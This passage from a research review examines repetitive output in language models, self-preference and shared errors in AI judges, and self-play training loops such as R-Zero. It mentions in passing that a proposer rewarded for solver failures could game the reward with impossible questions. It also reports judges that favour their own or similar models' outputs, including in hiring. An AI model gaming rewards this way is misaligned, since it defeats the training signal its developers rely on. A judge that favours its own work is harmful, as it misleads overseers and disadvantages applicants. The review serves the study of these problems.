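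Similarity scores can be misleading, as some of the example pairs in Jiang and colleagues' paper show. Two summaries of the Nissan R390, a sports car, score 0.855, but one describes a rally car with a 2.6-litre six-cylinder engine and the other a Le Mans racer with a 3.5-litre V8. Two essays on global warming score only 0.677, although both blame greenhouse gases and call for urgent action.

Another measure is the number of distinct answers, which *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses alongside the similarity score. A classifier compares each answer with the earlier ones and starts a new group if it finds no functional equivalent. The count is easier to interpret but ignores how many answers fall into each group. For example, nine metaphors about rivers and one about a thief give a count of two, and so do five of each.

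### Repetition within and between models

Jiang and colleagues measured how similar a model's answers to the same prompt were. For the 25 models they treat as the main ones, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. By comparison, pairs of answers to different prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Across the full list of models, the share of cases above 0.8 was lower, at about 70%, partly because the smallest models repeated themselves less. Qwen2-0.5B, for example, passed 0.8 on only 20% of prompts.

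In a test with 42 models, rewording the prompt made answers only slightly less similar. The average similarity was 0.821 for answers to the same wording and 0.781 for answers to an original prompt and its paraphrases. A proposer that varies only the phrasing of its questions may therefore get much the same answers.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 for pairs of the main models. Having the same developer explains only part of this pattern. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.882 with itself, 0.822 with the August version, 0.814 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.751 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It scored 0.790 with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which is lower than its score with DeepSeek-V3. Jiang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause, but they suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text that other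 models wrote.

They also tested whether automatic judges treat equally good answers equally. Twenty-five people rated each answer, and the researchers compared the average ratings with scores from language models and reward models. The correlation was weaker among answers of similar quality. Some weakening is expected, because leaving out the best and worst answers narrows the range of ratings, which lowers almost any correlation. But if a judge prefers one of several equally good answers, a training loop would apply that preference in every round.

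### Rivers, weavers and the 0.8 threshold

In the study's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues plotted 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models on a two-dimensional map. They saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver", and concluded that models from different developers converge on the same few ideas.

In 2026 another group of researchers re-examined this result using 750 time metaphors from 15 mostly newer models. They had a language model record what each answer compared time to. The answers contained 37 different comparisons in all. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and the rest were spread across many less common comparisons, including sculptors, pickpockets, fires and trains, instead of forming a second cluster. The group also labelled 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, which Jiang and colleagues had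 shared. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of those, thieves came second with 4.5%, and weavers and related images appeared in only 3.3%.

So the claim of two clusters was wrong, but the answers did concentrate on one idea. The less common comparisons also make the answers look more varied than they were. Of the 750 newer answers, 132 listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in those lists. Answers that gave a single metaphor used only the other 11. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics the group tested, so the results for time exaggerate how repetitive models usually are.

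The group's second objection is that the baseline uses answers to different prompts, which are bound to be less alike than answers to the same prompt, whoever writes them. A fairer comparison uses answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river and a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. A similarity above 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers share an idea.

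Some of the effect remains under this stricter test. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61.2% of pairs above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. It is unclear how unusual this is, because the river is an ancient metaphor for time and people might choose it about as often. The group tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of those they received.

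The two groups also disagree about remedies. Jiang and colleagues argued that developers need to fix the problem in training because a different sampling method had not removed it. The second group found no good evidence that this method increases variety, and tried changing the prompt instead. Asking for an original metaphor, or telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, made the answers more spread out in embedding space. With the strongest prompts, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labeller could classify. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled. The researchers didn't test whether the more varied answers were any good. These results suggest that better prompts could restore some variety in a training loop with little effort, though perhaps less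 than one would infer from the embedding scores.

### One model, several models and several people

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison with human answers in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They used 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and kept only languages in which most prompts had at least three human answers. They sampled 50 answers to each prompt from each of 23 models with publicly available weights. The table gives the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt, first using embedding models and then using a simpler measure of shared letters.

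| Measure | Same model, sampled twice | Two different models | Two different people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's embedding model | 0.857 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| BGE-M3 embedding model | 0.870 | not reported | 0.727 |
| Qwen3 embedding model | 0.866 | not reported | 0.666 |
| Shared four-character sequences | 0.275 | not reported | 0.133 |

The top row gives a rough estimate of the variety lost by using copies of one model. Replacing a second sample from the same model with a sample from a different model lowers similarity by 0.107, a little over half of the gap to the human figure. The remaining 0.093 is common to the models as a group, so mixing models would not close that part of the gap.

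Human answers also respond to the prompt, so this comparison removes much of the effect of a shared topic, but not the effect of a shared style. Two models that write in the same helpful, well-organised way could score higher than two people even if their ideas were no closer. The bottom row addresses the concern that embedding models might distort the comparison. Its score is the number of four-character sequences that two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. "River" contains "rive" and "iver", and "rivet" contains "rive" and "ivet", so the two words share one sequence out of three and score 0.33. The gap between models and people appears on this measure in all 13 languages, but style affects this measure too.

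The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could also distort the comparison. But when Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap in shared sequences barely changed. They report the figure for two different models using only one embedding model, so the difference between 0.107 and 0.093 is less certain than the overall gap.

The human answers also limit the comparison, because each prompt had only about three, all by different people. The fairest comparison for a single model would be a single person answering the same question 50 times, but nobody was asked to do this. A single person might repeat themselves as much as a model does. The gap is smaller when two different models are compared with two different people, and in Basque it reverses.

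The Basque results also point to a problem with treating low similarity as a success. Some of the smallest models scored as highly varied in languages they handled badly, but when Davey and colleagues read the output, they found incoherent strings of characters. Across the whole study, models that translated well into a language also gave less varied answers in it, even after the researchers excluded the cases in which models often failed to answer in the right language. This is an association, and the study can't establish whether greater competence causes the loss of variety. Even so, a loop's developers should check quality whenever a diversity score goes up.

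### Counting exact answers

One-word answers avoid most of these measurement problems because it is easy to tell whether two words match. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree" and sampled each model up to eight times per prompt. Asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, and asked for a tool, they answered "hammer" 95% of the time. Asked simply to pick a word, they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

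The models' answers were more concentrated than word frequency in written English would predict. The most popular answer in a category had an average share of 63%, but that share would have been 12% if models had chosen among the answers in proportion to each word's frequency. The models' answers were also more concentrated than human answers in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had comparable human data.

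Models that didn't give the most common answer often agreed on the second choice. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. Claude Fable 5 was less conventional than many models, naming gouda where most named cheddar, but it named gouda all eight times. On average it gave only 1.6 different answers in eight tries. A model's answers can therefore differ from those of other models and still have almost no variety across its own copies in a training loop.

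In the census, models from the same family also shared particular rare answers more often than their general tendency to give unusual answers would predict. The effect appeared only when Parikh pooled whole families, and no single pair of models stood out. For common answers, changing to another company's model would usually make no difference. One-word answers are an extreme case, though, and are weak evidence of how many ways a model can solve a problem or design a task.

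Parikh also examined intermediate versions of models from three openly documented training pipelines. The models moved most towards the common answers during supervised fine-tuning and changed little in later stages. If a loop starts from a fine-tuned model, much of the narrowing may therefore have already happened.

### From a snapshot to a loop

None of these studies trains a model on the answers it collects, so they measure variety only at the start of a loop. A repetitive model might stay exactly as repetitive for many rounds, or recover some variety if the rewards favoured unusual answers. The prompts also differ from those in many loops, which work on mathematics or programming, where all the answers to a question should agree and variety matters more in the questions and methods. A proposer can also see its earlier questions and avoid repeating them, whereas the samples in these studies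 are independent.

Snapshots are also least reliable for rare ideas, which according to the theory should disappear first. A set of 50 samples will often miss a rare idea that the model can still produce.

Comparing successive releases comes closer to showing change over time. In Parikh's census, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved towards the common answers from one release to the next, while Claude's fifth generation moved away from them. Developers change the data, model size and training method between releases, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of training on a model's own output.

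## Do models favour their own answers and share mistakes?

Repetitive answers would do less harm in a loop if the judge reliably rejected the bad ones. A judge that is a copy of the solver might accept bad answers because it favours its own text, a tendency called self-preference, or because it shares the solver's mistakes, as in the multiplication example. Researchers have mostly studied both problems in fixed models by giving a model answers from several sources and comparing its verdicts with a more reliable standard.

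### The first tests

Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether a model favours a text because it wrote that text. They found that leading models of the time favoured their own summaries of news articles and could sometimes identify them. Fine-tuning could make this self-recognition almost perfect, and the better a model recognised its own text, the more strongly it favoured it. The researchers also fine-tuned models on other properties of the text to check whether something besides recognition explained the preference.

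Such tests are hard to interpret because a model may prefer its own answer on merit. If a strong model's answers are better than a weak model's 90% of the time, the strong model should choose its own answers 90% of the time.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, give an example of how misleading raw preferences can be. Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B and chose its own 52.3% of the time, while Llama chose Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time. This looks like self-preference on Qwen's part. But a panel of three other models chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen was, if anything, slightly hard on itself. The researchers treat the panel's verdicts as the gold standard and define

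bias = win rate the judge gives itself − win rate the panel gives it

which is −2.2 percentage points for Qwen here. In a check on 100 pairs of answers, the panel agreed with human annotators on 74.

On this measure, small models look far more biased than large ones. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 41.7 points, while one with 14 billion scored 2.1. Some of that difference may come from random judging rather than favouritism. A judge that picks winners at random gives itself a win rate of 50%, so if its answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, its bias score is 42 points.

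### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Tasks with checkable answers don't need a panel. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics, factual questions and programming. Models that solved more tasks were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. On the mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 97% of the time when it chose its own answer, but it also chose its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong.

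Both figures can be true because the model was rarely the one that was wrong. Suppose it is right in 96 of 100 such pairs and chooses its own answer in all 96. If it also chooses its own answer in 86% of the other four, its preference for itself is still justified about 97% of the time. The 86% matters more for a training loop because it is closer to the rate at which a judge would accept the solver's mistakes. Having judges reason at length before giving a verdict lowered that figure.

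Even the 86% doesn't prove favouritism, since a model that can't solve a problem may judge anyone's answer to it poorly. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. The judge compared each inferior answer with the same better answer. The probability that it voted for its own answer, minus the probability that it voted for the other model's, is the excess that comes from judging itself.

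| Judge and task | Probability of voting for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. This excess was strongest in some of the larger models and appeared more on factual questions and open-ended instructions than on mathematics. The GPT-4 row comes from a rerun of the 2024 experiments on news summaries. In the rerun, GPT-5 decided which summary was better, and the bias reversed. Some other estimates are rough because Qwen2.5-72B got only 20 of the mathematics problems wrong.

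This is the right control for detecting favouritism, but some of the 89.6% that it removes could be error shared by the judge and the solver, which matters in a loop of copies. The control uses only questions that the judge itself failed. If the judge accepts wrong answers to those questions whoever wrote them, a solver with the same weights still gets rewarded for its errors. An unrelated judge might have failed on other questions.

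### Newer models and stricter criteria

Another way to hold quality constant is to have many judges rank the same answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. For each answer,

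rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own model

All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. For example, if the other judges place an answer 4.2nd on average and the model that wrote it places it 3rd, the bias is +1.2. Removing the scoring criteria didn't eliminate the bias, and revealing the models' names reduced it by only 0.09 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

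This result can come from differences in the judges' preferences but not from differences in answer quality, because every judge ranks the same answers. For example, a model that favours careful sourcing may write well-sourced answers and then rank them highly for the same reason. Without an answer key, we can't tell which judge's ranking is correct.

Precise criteria leave judges less room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges yes/no questions that a program could check, such as whether a text contained commas or whether code would pass a test. They divided each judge's false-positive rate on its own outputs by its average rate on outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On code, the ratio was about 20 for GPT-5 and 6 for GPT-oss-120B, but 0.97 for Gemma 3 12B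 and 0.83 for Qwen3 235B, neither clearly different from 1. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time overall, so its false-positive rate on its own code could still be low despite the high ratio. On simple instructions, ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1.

On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more strictly than those of unrelated models. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced but did not eliminate self-preference on simple instructions.

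Greater capability doesn't seem to remove models' bias about their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two benchmark judges had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Some models favoured their own answers and others disfavoured them, and the more capable models were not reliably less biased. Asking models to compare the answers on each of several dimensions, instead of giving one overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

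### Wording and labels

A judge could favour its own answers because it recognises them, or only because their wording is familiar. The style tests in *Beyond the Surface* point towards wording. When another model rewrote both sets of answers in the same style, the base Llama-3.1-8B model's bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in wording by having each of ten models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. All ten models then scored every selection on a seven-point scale. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection half the time, against 10% by chance.

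In the raw scores without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower and a smaller Qwen model scored its own 0.90 points lower. But nearly every judge liked Kimi's selections. Once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the average self-preference was zero.

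A bias returned when the selections were labelled. Judges gave an average of about 4.9 to selections labelled as their own and about 4.5 to those labelled as another language model's, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections with the "own" label. A developer could therefore introduce a bias by telling the judge whose work it is grading. Model names had no such effect in the medical study, perhaps because a name is a weaker cue than the words "your own".

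### What this can do to job applicants

In hiring, the same model may write a résumé and judge it. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became widespread and had several models write their own versions. After controls for content quality, major models' bias towards their own version over the human one ranged from 67% to 82%. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés.

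It is less clear that the models favoured their own writing over other models' writing. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own version of a résumé to Llama's, but GPT-4o and Llama showed no consistent preference for their own versions over those of other models. Much of the disadvantage may therefore fall on applicants who write without a language model, whichever model the employer uses. Telling the judge to ignore a résumé's origin, or adding the votes of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own text, reduced the bias against human-written résumés by between 17% and 63%.

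### Measuring how alike two models are

If shared habits and shared errors cause much of the bias, a judge should also favour other models that resemble it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured resemblance with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

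Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option on a multiple-choice question if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. For each question, we multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products, and then average over all the questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If they give the right option average probabilities of a and b, and each question has k options, then

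chance agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (k − 1)

Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right and are certain of every answer. Both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10, and they give the same wrong answer on 8 of those 10. Observed agreement is 0.78 and chance agreement is 0.653, so CAPA is 0.127 / 0.347, or 0.37. If the models had given different wrong answers on all 10, CAPA would be 0.13. An older measure, error consistency, depends only on whether each model was right, so it would be about 0.38 in both cases.

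Two copies of a model have a CAPA of 1 if they give 100% probability to one option on every question, but they can score much lower if their probability is spread over several options. For example, if a model gives 70% to the right option and 10% to each of the other three on every question, its CAPA with its own copy is zero, because its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options and two samples agree no more often than chance would predict. Copies share errors only to the extent that the model favours particular wrong answers.

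### Judges favour similar models

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a hard benchmark covering 14 subjects. The researchers measured each judge's similarity to the models separately, using CAPA on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The average correlation between the marks a judge gave the models and its similarity to them was 0.84.

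Accuracy explains some of this correlation, since good models earn higher marks and also resemble good judges. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). These are correlations, and the researchers note that proving causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

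A judge could produce this pattern without favouring its own model's answers, by working out its own answer and accepting whatever matches. In the CAPA example, one model marking the other this way would accept 8 of the other's 20 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 40%, and would reject 10 correct ones. A copy of the model being marked that was certain of every answer would accept all 20.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) applied this rule to real data, using one model as a judge and its answers as the key for marking other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. If a solver became more accurate than such a judge, it would start losing marks for correct answers.

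### Families on a panel

A judge may favour models from its own family because their answers are better, so a measure of family preference has to account for quality. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 verdicts from four model families, with no judge marking its own outputs. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi looked almost neutral. But that measure had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality, so they instead compared different judges' verdicts on the same candidate.

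| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every model family scores 3.4 to 8.4 points higher with a related judge, and Yi's bias is as large as Qwen's. Controlling for quality with human verdicts on a subset of the answers didn't reduce the effect.

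Familiar wording seems to account for much of this preference. The judges predicted text from their own family more easily, giving it about twice the average probability per token that they gave text from other families. Controlling for this predictability reduced the family coefficient in the statistical model by 61%. This is only an association, because the researchers didn't change the wording to see whether the verdicts changed.

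Changing the mix of model families on the panel altered 18.5% of outcomes relative to a balanced panel. The judges also picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the researchers reversed the order of the two answers.

### The same wrong answers

Kim and colleagues also measured how often models share errors, using answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking. Models were more likely to share a wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same architecture.

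More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. They also found that a student model gained more from training on a weaker model's labels when the two were less alike. If the trend toward shared errors continues, replacing a copy with another company's best model might add less independence than it used to.

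A forecasting study appears to give an even stronger result. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro compares this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

However, the way the study defines an error pushes the correlation up. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), so both models' errors on a question include the same outcome. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2 but are unrelated to each other and to the events. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's estimates have a variance of 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25 / 0.29, or 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore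 weak evidence of shared beliefs. The human figures come from earlier research, and a fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts on the same questions.

Spiro also found that all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This result is harder to explain away than the other one, and averaging the models' forecasts wouldn't remove the bias.

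### Are the questions to blame?

Hard questions can make unrelated models look alike. Suppose two models each get 95% of the easy questions right and 45% of the hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Both are 70% accurate overall. From that accuracy alone, we would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 58% of the questions, but the actual figure would be 70.5%, even if the models share nothing but the test. A tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key could also lead unrelated models to give the same answer and have it marked wrong.

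In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data with a statistical model that gives every answer option its own difficulty. Most of the excess correlation shrank, and some turned slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty wasn't an important cause of the trend with capability.

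The new analysis also has a problem, because it estimates question difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the correlations almost vanished, because the analysis treated any question those models all got wrong as hard. The correlations reappeared when they added other companies' models. In the larger and more varied dataset, models still clustered by developer and family, and differences in subject knowledge didn't explain the clusters. Some of the similarity therefore seems to come from the models' origins, but its size depends on which models the analysis includes.

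Evidence is mixed on whether models do worse on questions that people find ambiguous. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) reports that, across 68 survey questions, a language model was less accurate on those that people answered inconsistently when asked twice (a rank correlation of 0.64). But in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a study of automatic short-answer marking, disagreement between human markers didn't reliably predict which items were hard for models.

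The test itself can also create shared errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Independent samples from one model showed no such groups, but groups appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the strongest pattern came from a preference for particular answer letters, most of all in Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. When Ali counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right with the options in four different orders, little remained beyond the effect of a few near-duplicate models. However, the method could easily miss a small group of related errors.

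The right fix depends on why the models share a mistake. If the question is hard for every model, replacing the judge won't help much, and the loop needs an outside check. If only one model family tends to make the mistake, a judge from another family might catch it. If the copies share a misleading example in their prompts, changing the prompts would be easier than replacing the judge or adding an outside check.

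### Why a biased judge need not make training worse

None of these tests involves training a model on the judge's verdicts, and training can cancel some biases. Suppose a judge adds 0.3 to the score of every answer from its own model. In GRPO, all the answers in a group usually come from the same solver, so the group mean also rises by 0.3 and every advantage stays the same. An "own work" label would also make no difference if it raised all the scores equally. A uniform bonus like this matters when answers from different models compete, such as on a leaderboard or in training data drawn from several models.

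A preference among the solver's own answers, such as one for the most predictable wording, doesn't cancel. But Awuni and colleagues compared text from different model families, and one model's answers may differ less in predictability. Shared errors also don't cancel if the solver makes them only some of the time, as with the dropped carry. If the solver always makes the same mistake, all its answers earn the same score and the update doesn't correct the mistake.

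A bias can also change in size during training. It might have less effect on which answers are rewarded once they all have the favoured style, or it might grow if training on that style makes it even more familiar to a judge that shares the solver's weights.

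## Experiments in which one model sets and solves its own problems

The tests so far used fixed models, but other researchers have run whole training loops in which one copy of a model writes problems and another copy learns by solving them. The design comes from robotics, where a proposer earned a reward whenever the solver failed. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) applies it to text, with a proposer that writes questions on a given topic, such as arithmetic. A proposer rewarded only for the solver's failures could earn the full reward by writing impossible questions, which is another reason to favour tasks that the solver sometimes gets right.

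### How R-Zero works

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts a proposer and a solver from the same checkpoint and then trains them separately on mathematics. No program or answer key checks the work. The proposer is prompted to write a new competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.

Each iteration begins by training the proposer while the solver stays frozen. The solver answers every proposed question ten times. If s is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer earns

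uncertainty reward = 2 × min(s, 1 − s)

When five of the ten answers agree, s is 0.5, the smaller of s and 1 − s is also 0.5, and the reward is 1. When nine agree, s is 0.9, the smaller number is 0.1, and the reward is only 0.2. (Some later papers leave out the factor of two.)

A repetition penalty then lowers the reward for similar questions. It groups questions by BLEU, a score for how many word sequences two texts have in common, and subtracts from each question's reward the fraction of the batch in its group. If a quarter of the batch consists of near-copies of one question, each loses 0.25. A question with s = 0.5 keeps a reward of 0.75, while one with s = 0.9 drops to zero, the lowest reward allowed.

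Next, the proposer stays frozen and writes 8,000 questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and a filter keeps the questions whose most common answer appears three to seven times. That answer becomes the label, and the solver trains on a majority-vote reward. The updated proposer and solver then start the next iteration.

The filter removes questions that are too easy and questions whose answers vary so widely that the question may be ambiguous. Removing the easy questions also removes those on which the vote is most trustworthy. Every label the solver learns from matched at most seven of its ten attempts, and some matched only three.

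### Gains that don't last

In three iterations, R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to about 49. With questions from an untrained proposer, the solver reached 45.0, so most of the gain depended on training the proposer. In the fourth iteration, the score fell to 46.5. A smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first iteration. Both models still scored well above their starting points when the runs ended.

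The labels became less accurate with each iteration. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 200 questions from each iteration and treated its answers as correct. By that standard, 79% of the labels were right in the first iteration, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Using Google's Gemini as the reference instead gave lower figures and a steeper fall. The table shows these figures for the 4B model and for a variant that uses a single set of weights to both propose and solve problems.

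| Iteration | Score, separate copies | Correct labels | Score, shared weights | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

Wrong labels alone don't explain the timing of the decline. The 0.6B model began to get worse when about 71% of its labels were right, while the 4B model was still improving with 49%. Huang and colleagues conclude that something else contributes, perhaps a loss of variety or the amplification of the model's own biases. The comparison isn't decisive, because a smaller model may tolerate less noise. The number of wrong labels is also little guide to how coherent the errors are, which determines whether they cancel out.

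The shared-weights variant is this experiment's closest test of sameness. It did worse at every stage, and Huang and colleagues suspect that a model which sets its own problems becomes overconfident about them. The two jobs could also interfere with each other when one set of weights has to learn both. The better arm still used two copies of one model, so the result favours letting copies diverge over keeping them identical. It doesn't show what effect an unrelated proposer would have.

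### How the proposer narrows

Dineen and colleagues tested a version of this loop in which the solver learns from the proposer's stated answers instead of a majority vote. They ran it for five iterations to see what happened to the questions.

One of their measures is the Vendi score, an effective number of question types. It starts from a table of the similarities between all pairs of questions, calculates the table's eigenvalues, scales them so that they add up to 1, and takes

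Vendi score = exp( −Σ λ ln λ )

where λ stands for each scaled eigenvalue. If all the questions are identical the score is 1, and if they are all unrelated it equals the number of questions. The score also handles the case that defeats a simple count of distinct answers. If metaphors about rivers and thieves have nothing in common, five of each score 2.0, while nine rivers and one thief score about 1.4.

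Nearly all the narrowing happened between the first and second iterations. The Vendi score, the entropy of the proposer's output and the average difficulty of the questions all shifted sharply then and barely moved afterward. For the 8B model, the questions from the first iteration had a Vendi score of 40.0, and adding those from four more iterations raised it only to 42.2. Self-BLEU, which measures shared word sequences within a set of questions, stayed flat throughout, so a developer who tracked only wording would have missed the narrowing. Benchmark scores might not have revealed it either, since the 4B solver in Huang and colleagues' runs was still improving in the third iteration.

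Some of the late questions were also very easy. In the fifth iteration, the 8B proposer, still instructed to write competition problems, wrote a question about how many batches a girl needs to bake 60 cookies if she has five trays that hold twelve cookies each and uses all of them in every batch.

The reward should have discouraged such questions, but GRPO may have made recovery difficult. Only 6.4% of the 8B proposer's final questions fell in the difficulty band that earns a reward. GRPO compared the proposer's questions in groups of four. If questions during training missed the band at the same rate and independently of one another, about 77% of the groups (0.936⁴) would have contained no rewarded question and so provided no training signal.

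Dineen and colleagues' remedy, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random 15% or 25% of the tokens in the proposer's vocabulary before each batch by setting their probability to zero. It spares tokens needed for formatting. Because the blocked set keeps changing, the proposer can't keep using the same phrases. The table shows the solver's average score on six mathematics benchmarks after five iterations.

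| Share of the proposer's vocabulary blocked | 4B solver | 8B solver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training at all | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| None | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 15% | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25% | 36.5 | 43.8 |

Five iterations improved the 8B model by half a point without the mask and by almost five points with the stronger mask. The stronger mask hurt the 4B model, which may have too little capacity to find good wording around the gaps.

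The average makes the 8B result look more solid than it is. More than four-fifths of the improvement over the unmasked loop comes from three competition tests with a total of only 100 questions, and the masked solver did slightly worse on MATH500, which has 500 questions. A follow-up by Dineen and colleagues gives better evidence that masking helps. They took the final questions from both 8B runs, kept those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a fresh 4B model on each set. The model trained on the masked proposer's questions scored 41.3, and the one trained on the unmasked proposer's scored 38.2. The more varied questions were therefore better training material even when every question had a reliable answer.

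The mask did not improve accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini judged that the unmasked 8B proposer answered its own questions correctly 81% of the time in the first iteration, 46% in the second and 38% in the fifth. With the mask, accuracy fell from 62% to 32%. One question asked how many litres flow in two minutes if a six-litre jug takes 30 seconds to fill. The proposer's answer was 4, the number of jugs, while all ten of the solver's attempts correctly gave 24. Copies that train separately don't go on sharing every mistake, and in a case like this their disagreement could flag a bad answer.

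### Different words, same skill

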